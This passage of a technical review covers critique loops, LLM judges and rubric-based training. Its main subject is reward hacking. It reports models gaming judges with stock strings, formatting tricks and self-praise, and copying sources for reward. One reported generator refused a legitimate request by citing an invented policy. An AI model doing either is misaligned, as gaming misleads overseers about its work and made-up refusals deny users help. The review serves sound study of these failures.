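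Biddulph and Carroll suggest using GEPA in a similar way to look for flaws in a reward before training a model on it. In the word-chain task, for example, the optimized prompt could show a developer the need to remove the model's commentary before the grader sees the chain. But this search can miss exploits. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so training may find strategies that never appear in GEPA's prompts. Showing GEPA sample answers from a trained model closed part of the gap in reward.

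A hack that the model already performs is harder to find, because the optimizer doesn't have to add it to the prompt. An early version of the word-chain task asked the model to assess each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye". Even before optimization, the model often left out the criticism, which gave the grader nothing to object to, so an optimized prompt didn't have to mention this. Biddulph and Carroll changed the task to demand as many objections as possible, so that the model would no longer avoid criticism by default. In Wahi's loop, a model that already used the vocabulary the judge rewarded would have scored well from the start, and the prompt would have shown no sign of the hack.

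A prompt can also be too long for a person to check easily. *PrefPO* (2026) reports that existing optimizers produced prompts that were 14.7 times their original length or had 34 per cent repetitive content. An LLM judge can read them instead, but it can be wrong about what counts as a hack. On a test of following instructions, such a judge flagged 86 per cent of the prompts optimized with TextGrad as attempts to game the evaluation, and 37 per cent of those optimized with PrefPO's own method. It also flagged 12.8 per cent of the original prompts. One of these asked for startup ideas for developing regions and required the answer to be in English. The judge treated this requirement as suspicious because the task had no criterion about language. The much higher rates after optimization are still informative, but a flag on a single prompt may be very weak evidence of hacking.

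Even when a rule is short and clear, its wording may not show where it came from. In Wahi's example, a limit on the length of a contract belongs in the prompt if it comes from a professional standard, but it is overfitting if the optimizer inferred it from three failed test cases that happened to exceed the limit. Recording a labelled reason for each change would help, but *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticizes GEPA for not doing so. Starting with a defective prompt, GEPA lowered accuracy on school maths from 23.8 to 13.5 per cent, while a method that stated and tested a hypothesis about each failure raised it to 87.6 per cent from the same prompt.

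The position of an instruction can also matter. One of Wahi's prompts had a section that opened with an emphatic order to read a reference file, and the model timed out on four cases where it had no access to files. Adding a line further down against using file tools when none were available fixed two of the cases. Putting nearly the same line at the top, with a statement that it took priority, fixed all four. A person checking either version would have found the correct instruction.

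The model that reviewed proposals in Wahi's loops had the same difficulty. It approved six changes that lowered the pass rate when the program ran the tests, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

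## Turning critiques into training signals

A critique loop requires several model calls for every report it improves. To get the same effect without the extra calls, a company can run the loop in advance on many tasks and train the generator on the results. It can train the generator to imitate the revised answers, or use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, combined both approaches in an early and influential method.

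### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without anyone having to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would recommend an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. They prompted it to identify what was harmful in its answer, then to rewrite the answer with the harm removed. The revised answer described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

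The "constitution" consisted of 16 principles, and each round of critique and revision used one of them at random. The model went through four rounds for each of 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of which another model had written. Bai and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the revisions from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The revision examples omit the critiques, so the new model learns to give the revised answer straight away.

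No step in this stage selects the highest-scoring revision. A critic's mistake can do harm only if the reviser acts on it, as in Pan and colleagues' essay loop.

Bai and colleagues measured progress with preference models, a type of reward model, which were trained only on human comparisons and were not used in the revision. The harmlessness score rose with each of the four revisions, while the score for helpfulness alone fell. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and that the benefit of later ones was less obvious. They also warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores, such as those of the later revisions. The evidence that the first revision helps is therefore much better than the evidence that the fourth does.

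Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Critiquing first improved the scores of small models' revisions but made almost no difference for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The large model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. This is probably because the revision request already listed what to remove (anything harmful, racist, illegal and so on), so a capable model didn't need a critique to identify it. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they put the full requirements of a writing task into the first prompt. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique is a poor guide to why an answer changed.

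In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, along with one of the principles, and chooses the less harmful answer. These choices, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, are used to train a new preference model. Reinforcement learning then trains the model that wrote the answers to get higher scores from the preference model.

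Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful than one trained with human labels for harm. The comparison was a little unfair to the label-trained assistant, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer reasoned refusals to evasive ones, while the earlier workers who supplied the labels had no such instruction and often rewarded evasion.

Models given too much of this training produced a real version of the stock sentence in the delivery report. They could be excessively harsh, or add reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, explained why, and then added "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law.

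They report several remedies, which they judged mainly by reading samples. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and used all 16 principles for the labels instead of one throughout. They also made the labels less confident, because when the labelling model reasoned before choosing, it became almost certain of one answer, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Forcing the probabilities into the range from 40 to 60 per cent worked better. These labels still show which answer won, but they train the preference model to score the two answers closer together.

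Anthropic has since published the constitutions it uses for its Claude models, first a list of principles in 2023 and then a much longer document in January 2026.

### From a rubric to a number

The preference model in Constitutional AI gives one overall score. Rubric-based reinforcement learning builds the score from a list of criteria written for each prompt. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

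R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge says the answer meets it and 0 if not. A rubric for the delivery report might give 5 points for identifying the cause, 3 for warehouse figures and 2 for a recommendation. A report with the cause and a recommendation but no figures would get 0.7.

The usual training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The generator writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each reward with the others:

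Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If the advantage Aᵢ is positive, training makes every token of that answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

The judge may explain its verdicts, but training uses only the score. In a revision loop, the generator can read that the report lacks warehouse figures and add them, whereas in training it has to produce a report with figures by chance and receive a higher reward for it. Experiments with rubric-based training therefore show how critics fail under strong optimization pressure, over hundreds of updates and many thousands of answers, but not what written feedback adds.

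The formula for the advantage also means that an accurate judge can still be useless for training, because if every answer in a group gets the same score, the model has nothing to learn from the comparison. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four programs that checked medical claims against evidence, and found that a checker's usefulness for training depended on the spread of its outputs during training, not on its accuracy on a separate test.

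### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

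Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Requiring all three to agree makes this a cautious estimate.

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
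| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the judge more. Once real progress slows, there are fewer deserved new credits, so the same number of undeserved ones makes up a larger share. Better evidence comes from HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

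Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds of roughly equal size. Suppose the rubric for the delivery report requires it to name the cause of the delays and show that the cause came first. The judge might give credit to a report that names the cause but says nothing about timing, which meets only half of the criterion. It might infer the order of events from scattered dates when the report never states it. Or it might accept a general discussion of carriers because it is on topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these errors are basic limitations of grading by rubric. That is plausible, but GPT-5.4 wrote all the descriptions on which the categories are based, and the way it writes descriptions may have made the two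 judges look more alike.

They also devised a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model under training writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the program compares how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)],

per token. As the model learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it, Δ rises towards zero. In each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, the training score gave no such warning and was still near its maximum at the end. But Δ measures how well a model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

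### When the rubric is incomplete

The medical run with the strong judge had such a fault. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they compared them without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

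Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that require a check of the facts, or the absence of something, carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the answers satisfied more of the first type (up from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent) and slightly fewer of the second (down from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent). They also grew longer and contained more false claims. Rubric writers can easily list what a good medical answer should mention, but they can't list every way it could be wrong or long-winded.

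HealthBench couldn't have exposed this problem, even though physicians wrote it. About three quarters of its weight also goes to things an answer should include, and the model's score there was still rising. An outside rubric can show that a judge is misapplying the training rubric, but it may miss whatever both rubrics leave out.

No people read the answers in these comparisons, and each configuration was trained only once. The link between the rubric's balance and the loss of quality is also only a correlation. Retraining with different rubric weights would test whether the balance causes the loss.

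### Answers that copy their sources

A reward can be incomplete even when it has a single criterion. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied systems that retrieve passages and write an answer from them. To discourage made-up claims, developers reward faithfulness, the share of the answer's sentences that a checking model finds supported by the passages. The easiest way for a system to write a supported sentence is to copy it from a passage.

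Let ρ be the share of copied sentences in an answer, s_c the share of copied sentences that the passages support, and s_a the share for sentences the model wrote itself. The reward is then

R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

In one human-labelled dataset, 1.9 per cent of copied sentences and 12.2 per cent of other sentences lacked support. At those rates, a model that goes from copying nothing to copying every sentence raises R from 0.878 to 0.981, without its own sentences becoming any more reliable.

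Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO. They also tried two common defences: a penalty for drifting from the original model (a KL penalty) and a penalty for copying. These are the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. All columns except length are percentages, and the last column shows how often the answer contained the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected facts |
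|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

In every case, the reward rose while the answers got worse. When copying was penalized, the model declined most questions, and many of the sentences it still wrote were uninformative, such as "The song was released."

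This is reward hacking, but the copied sentences don't exploit the critic. The checker correctly marks them as supported by the passages, so a more accurate checker wouldn't help. Whether copying is bad depends on what readers want. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) trains models to copy on purpose, with gains of 12 to 24 points on a test of faithfulness. But a 14-word answer that omits the expected facts is hard to defend, whether or not readers want copied text.

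Pham and colleagues' own remedy rewards individual sentences, and only those that the model wrote itself, that add information beyond the question, and that the passages support. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of the models' own sentences fell by 38 per cent, and the number of supported ones rose by 46 per cent. However, judges of whole answers rated the results only about as good as the original models' answers.

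### Judges that reason before they score

Some models learn to praise their own responses. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following instructions, models added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to persuade the judge. Adding two criteria that required the judge to check for such tricks solved the problem in that project.

Other tricks are less obvious. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a run in which the share of factual answers that GPT-4o judged correct jumped from about 5 to 95 per cent around step 400. Only 6.7 per cent of the answers judged correct contained the reference answer. The model being trained, Qwen3-4B, had started using headings, bullet points and bold text, which led the judge to mark wrong answers correct. Three other models trained normally, perhaps because they seldom produced that format to begin with. Lyu and colleagues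 use this kind of condition to predict which loophole a model finds first. Because an accident like this is hard to reconstruct, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the judge before training.

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the design that Gao and colleagues had used for reward models. A large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for human readers and scored answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Its scores were used to train smaller judges. Some of these learned to give a score directly, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. The smaller judges then supplied the reward used to train three generators,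 and the reference judge graded the generators on 1,000 new requests.

| Small judge | Agreement with reference judge | Reference score during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, imitated reasoning | 85.9 | Rose very high |
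| 8 billion, imitated reasoning | 89.3 | Rose very high |

(The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure that allows for chance agreement, multiplied by 100.)

With almost every judge, the training score ended near the maximum of 9. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall in the reference judge's score, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers predicted training results poorly. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed less with the reference judge than either of the 14-billion ones did, yet only the generators trained with it kept improving by the reference judge's scores.

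Liu and colleagues then read the answers. One user had asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The best-scoring generator, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a line marking the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy banning exactly this request. It did the same in the 100 or so examples they inspected. The answers were worthless to a user, but two judges had scored them highly.

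Adding rules against the trick to the reference judge's prompt didn't stop it, unlike the extra criteria in *AdvancedIF*. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answer with a baseline. The small Llama model scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2. It scored only 39.1 on hard prompts, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 86.2, just behind OpenAI's o3. That version made up extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's and favour that answer.

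Unlike the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reference score kept rising, so anyone looking only at the graph would have thought that reasoning judges had solved the problem. But the reference judge wasn't really independent of the small judges. A small judge trained to imitate its reasoning probably picks up its weaknesses too, so a trick that fools the small judge would also fool the reference judge. This would explain why reasoning judges trained without imitation didn't lead to the same high reference scores. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training, but OpenAI made both it and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share weaknesses.

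*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that models trained on an overly strict judge's verdicts learned to refuse questions they could answer, if the judge tended to reject correct answers of that kind. A copy of the judge's verdicts had the same effect as the judge itself, while a scrambled copy had almost none.

Training against an imperfect judge doesn't always end this badly. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models explained decisions made by coded rules, so a program could calculate each answer's true reward. Judges did no harm if their errors left the ranking of answers unchanged, and one of these judges was a language model. The generators had only 4 billion parameters and the task was narrow, but the result fits the algebra, since a judge that marks every answer 2 points too high leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

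### Training on answers improved by criticism

Some recent methods try to bring the critic's words back into training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, began with a model that reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards could no longer improve. It still failed about 29 per cent of its training problems, mostly in mathematics, on all four attempts. The researchers gave it three kinds of criticism of its failed solutions and counted the problems it then solved at least once:

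| Criticism | Failed problems then solved |
|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
| The same, with the correct final answer | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step critique by a model | 55.4% |

The reviser benefited from an explanation of where the solution went wrong. Telling it the right answer was no more useful than telling it that the old one was wrong. A detailed critique may also contain part of the solution, such as the corrected step, so some of the gain may come from the critic rather than the reviser.

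Their method, Critique-GRPO, builds this into training. The generator writes several solutions to each problem. If all of them are wrong, it reads a critique of each and tries again. The program adds some of the new solutions to the group, preferably correct ones, and calculates each solution's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Training then makes the successful rewrites more likely in response to the problem alone, without the old solution or the critique. It gives extra weight to the parts of a rewrite that the generator would have been unlikely to produce by itself.

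On eight reasoning tests, Qwen3-8B scored about 4.5 points higher on average with this method than with ordinary GRPO. When the model wrote its own critiques, it scored 16.7 points higher than with GRPO on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, which is a difference of five questions out of 30.

The critique helps the model find a better answer, but a numerical score still determines whether training reinforces that answer. Constitutional AI's first stage relies more on the written critiques, since it trains on the revisions without scoring them. In Critique-GRPO, the score can come from an exact check against the answer key, so a persuasive but wrong solution earns no reward. Zhang and colleagues also allow a model's critique to determine whether a solution is correct, and then a solution that misleads the critic could earn a reward, as the invented policies did with Liu and colleagues' judges.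 Critique-GRPO was tested on reasoning problems with known answers, so the results give little idea of how it would perform on an essay or a delivery report, where the critic's opinion may be the only score available.

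## Which of a critic's errors get exploited

A critic makes many kinds of mistakes, and a loop usually exploits only a few of them. A critic might give full marks to a report consisting of a single bracket, but this does no harm if the generator never produces one. Lyu and colleagues expressed this condition as a number that a developer can calculate before training.

### The exposure rule

A pattern's exposure is the number of undeserved rewards it should earn in each training step at the start of a run:

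exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses in which the generator produces the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the generator produces 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards. One with rates of 0.5 and 90 per cent earns about 1.2. The second pattern fools the judge more reliably, but the rule predicts that training will pick up the first one sooner.

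Two of Lyu and colleagues' runs had almost exactly these rates. The first pattern was the line "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", with no answer attached. The second was a claim that unnamed theorems proved the answer. The generator started with the first pattern in both runs, exploiting it after 50 steps in one and 60 in the other.

All the experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as the generator and gave it maths problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns known to fool such judges, including a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:". The original generator almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers first fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with each pattern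 replacing 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting models.

There were 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without planted patterns. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, and exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all of them:

| Prediction based on | First exploits identified, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 |
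| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 |
| How often the generator produces it | 2 |

In five of these runs, the first exploited pattern ranked highest on neither factor. Acceptance alone did better at the easier task of distinguishing patterns the generator exploited at some point from those it never exploited. In the 24 runs with the main four judges, acceptance ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 97.4 per cent for exposure.

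A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. Extra training in checking maths answers raised one judge's accuracy from 93.3 to 97.9 per cent, but it also raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted "{" as an answer from 13 to 63 per cent. On hard problems, the generator exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one.

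Exposure predicts the first exploit but not necessarily the last. In one run, "{" took over first, but "Thought process:", which the judge accepted more often, later replaced it. Once the first exploit fills most of a group of answers, the group's average reward is high, and only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate can beat that average. Over a long run, the acceptance rate probably matters more than exposure, as long as the generator still produces the pattern occasionally. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues had the judge reject the pattern that had taken over before, but another took over only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

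### Why hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Training used GRPO with eight answers per group, where a rewarded answer's advantage is about 2.5 if it is the only one rewarded and about 0.5 if it is one of six. The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and about two thirds of those to easy ones, so a successful exploit earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

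An exploit also has to do better than an honest attempt. A pattern that the judge accepts 61 per cent of the time is a big improvement for a generator whose answers normally pass 21 per cent of the time. For one whose answers pass 64 per cent of the time, it is slightly worse than trying to solve the problem. Lyu and colleagues tested a score that allows for this, with q as the normal acceptance rate:

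p × (FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

It identified the same 12 first exploits and ranked exploited patterns above unexploited ones 99.3 per cent of the time. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. But the arithmetic suggests that a loop for delivery reports would be most likely to pad in quarters where the real cause is hard to find.

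The general rule probably holds for larger models, because training can't reinforce an answer that the generator never samples. The specific numbers may not hold. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common in the main runs, but that threshold comes from one small generator and runs of 300 steps. The planted patterns also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the 12 runs with exploitation began from only three starting models. Six further runs used a more realistic share of planted examples, with two patterns planted in 3 to 3.8 per cent of them, and exposure identified the first exploit in all six. Because the patterns were planted, these experiments don't explain how a model comes to produce them in the first place.

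Applying the rule also requires a list of patterns to test. Lyu and colleagues had one because earlier studies had published strings that fool maths judges. A company that trains a model to write delivery reports has no such list. Its judge also makes smaller errors, overrating a report by a point or two rather than accepting a bracket as an answer.

### What comments add

Lyu and colleagues' judges returned only a verdict, so the generator had to produce an exploit by chance before training could reward it. A critic that writes comments can prompt the generator to produce one. Suppose the generator puts the stock sentence about the "broader operational context" in one of every 200 delivery reports. If the critic comments that a report lacks context, the generator might add the sentence to half of its revisions. The sentence would then be scored a hundred times as often after one round, even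 though the critic scores it no higher than before.

This is an inference from the exposure rule and has not been tested directly. A direct test would give one generator the critic's comments and another only its scores, then measure how soon each found the same error planted in the critic.

Good evidence supports one part of the argument, that comments quickly change what a model produces. Zhang and colleagues' critiques helped a model solve far more of its failed problems than a bare "incorrect" did. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) replaced a judge's critiques with a sentence stating whether the last answer was correct, and training worked less well. These tasks had known answers, so the results show that comments help a model find good solutions faster, but not whether they also help it find exploits faster. They may have done so in Wahi's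 compliance loop, where the model that diagnosed failures could read the failed cases and may have picked up terms the judge favoured.

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) worked out how much more an agent can learn from a comment than from a score. In their model, the agent tries something and reads a comment, but never sees its reward. It starts with a set of hypotheses about what earns rewards and drops those that the comments contradict. They measure a task's difficulty by its transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which the comments on earlier attempts are never enough to determine the next one's reward.

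One of their examples is a solution with L steps and K options for each step. The last column works this out for 5 steps with 10 options each, ignoring constant factors:

| Feedback | Difficulty grows like | 5 steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | K^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | K × L | 50 |
| How to correct that step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

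With only right-or-wrong feedback, the agent may have to try every combination. Once it knows where the first mistake is, it can fix one step at a time. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) applies the same measure to model training and argues that critiques are no harder to learn from than rewards, provided they reflect differences in reward.

Xu, Nie and colleagues assume that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average the comments fit the true hypothesis at least as well as any other. If the true hypothesis describes a useful delivery report, a critic that always asks for context violates this assumption, and the guarantee no longer applies. But if the hypothesis describes what the critic likes, its comments may be unbiased, and the same mathematics predicts that the generator will learn the critic's tastes quickly. This second reading extends their theory, which they developed for feedback on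 the real goal.

Comments speed up honest repairs too, so they may not change the balance between repairs and exploits, and may even improve it if most of them describe real faults. They also can't reveal every weakness in a critic. A judge that accepts a lone bracket wouldn't suggest one, so comments probably help a loop find preferences the critic can state, such as favoring certain words, more than they help it find glitches.

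### When one model writes and judges

Lyu and colleagues chose the doses so that the two factors in exposure varied independently. When the same model writes and judges, the factors may rise together. Suppose a generator makes mistake A in 4 per cent of its answers and mistake B in 1 per cent. One judge accepts A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while another does the reverse. The judges are equally lenient when averaged across the two mistakes, but over 256 answers the first would give about 8.7 undeserved rewards and the second 4.1. A model that overlooks the mistakes it makes most often would be like the first judge.

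Models often prefer their own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles, and all three favoured their own. GPT-4 also recognized its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own text better, the models' preference for it grew roughly in proportion. In one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred another writer's summary if the researchers labelled it as the model's own.

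A model may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chooses that answer just as often, it isn't favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, this difficulty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference.

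No self-preference remained on Panickssery and colleagues' news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, especially in larger models. On the knowledge test MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer 62 per cent of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it chose another model's wrong answer.

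A critique loop can exploit any mistake that the generator makes and the critic misses, whether because the critic is biased towards the generator's output or because it can't solve the problem. If the critic can't solve the problem, replacing it with a different model of similar ability might not help much, because the same problems may be hard for that model too.

Critics can favour their own work even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to have wrongly reported a pass for its own program as for an unrelated model's. It was also the most accurate judge overall, at 97 per cent. The gap may be partly due to subtler bugs in GPT-5's own programs.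 Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but it varied a lot, and two of the 12 judges were slightly stricter with their own code than with other models' code.

One likely reason for real self-preference is that models overrate text they find predictable. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared model and human verdicts on the same pairs of answers. Most of the models they could test rated the more predictable answer more favorably than people did, whether or not the model had written it. The researchers couldn't measure predictability for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference in their study.

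*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect between related models. The researchers had judges from four model families compare the same answers, so differences in the answers' quality couldn't explain differences between judges. Each family's answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the others. Judges also assigned about twice the probability per token to their own family's wording. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove predictability caused the effect.

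A model finds text predictable when it would be likely to write that text itself. So if one model is both writer and critic, the phrases it produces most often are also those it tends to overrate, which gives them high exposure. This explanation fits Xu and colleagues' translation study, in which models overrated another system's work after rewording it in their own style.

How much judges favor their own or their family's answers depends on the model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 positions higher on average than other judges did, and asking for an overall ranking without a rubric barely changed which answers they thought strong or weak. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 underrated its own answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2 overrated its own by about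 as much. Both studies measured single judgments, whereas in Pan and colleagues' essay loop one model wrote and judged the essays for five rounds. Scores from a fresh copy of that judge stayed close to the human marks, so sharing a model doesn't always lead to a large shared error.

### How far a loop moves from its starting point

Exposure applies to patterns that someone has already identified. Wahi gives a limit that also covers unknown errors, based on how far optimization has changed the generator's behaviour. Let g₀ be the average gap between score and quality at the start, g the gap afterwards, and d the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new outputs from the original ones. If the critic's error on any output always lies within a range of width M, then

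|g − g₀| ≤ M√(d/2).

Moving probability from some outputs to others can change the average error by at most M times the amount moved. That amount is at most √(d/2), by Pinsker's inequality.

Suppose the delivery critic is never more than 1 point too harsh or 3 points too generous, so that M = 4. If the loop draws n drafts from an unchanged generator and keeps the highest-scoring one, d is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives these limits:

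| Drafts per report | Largest possible d | Most the gap can grow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 1.2 points |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.3 points |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3.8 points |

Even without the bound, the gap could never grow by more than 4 points, so at 16 drafts the bound adds almost no information. Developers can also apply the bound to training if they measure how far the new model's outputs have moved. For prompt edits, they would also have to measure the change in outputs, not the length of the edit.

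It is tempting to conclude that a method which moves the generator further is more dangerous. Wahi disproves this with a generator that gives three answers equally often. All three are worthless (Q = 0), but the critic gives the second one a score of 1 and the others 0, so the average gap starts at 0.33. Each of two methods can leave the generator alone or make one change:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Divergence | Gap |
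|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Method A's change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Method B's change | 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Method A can move about 20 times as far as method B, but only away from the overrated answer, so its gap is never larger than it was at the start. Method B's small change makes the gap larger.

If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst-case gap is at least as large. Training might be able to produce every behaviour that prompting can, but Wahi notes that this depends on the model and method. Even if it can, training may never find the worst behaviour, and a prompt optimizer with good feedback might find a bad one quickly.

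Wahi also calculated the effects of two flawed critics in an example with five possible answers, where quality is measured from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.31. The first critic overrates two poor answers that the generator rarely gives. Using this critic to select the best of more and more samples first raises quality to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. A more restricted method, meant to resemble prompting within a limited budget, ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on the rare answers. The second critic overrates a worthless answer that the generator already gives half the time. With this critic, the restricted method raises the critic's score from 0.75 to 0.87 while quality falls to 0.04. The distributions are made up, but the results are consistent with the exposure rule that limiting how far a loop can move gives little protection against a mistake the generator already makes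 often.

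## Training and correcting the critic

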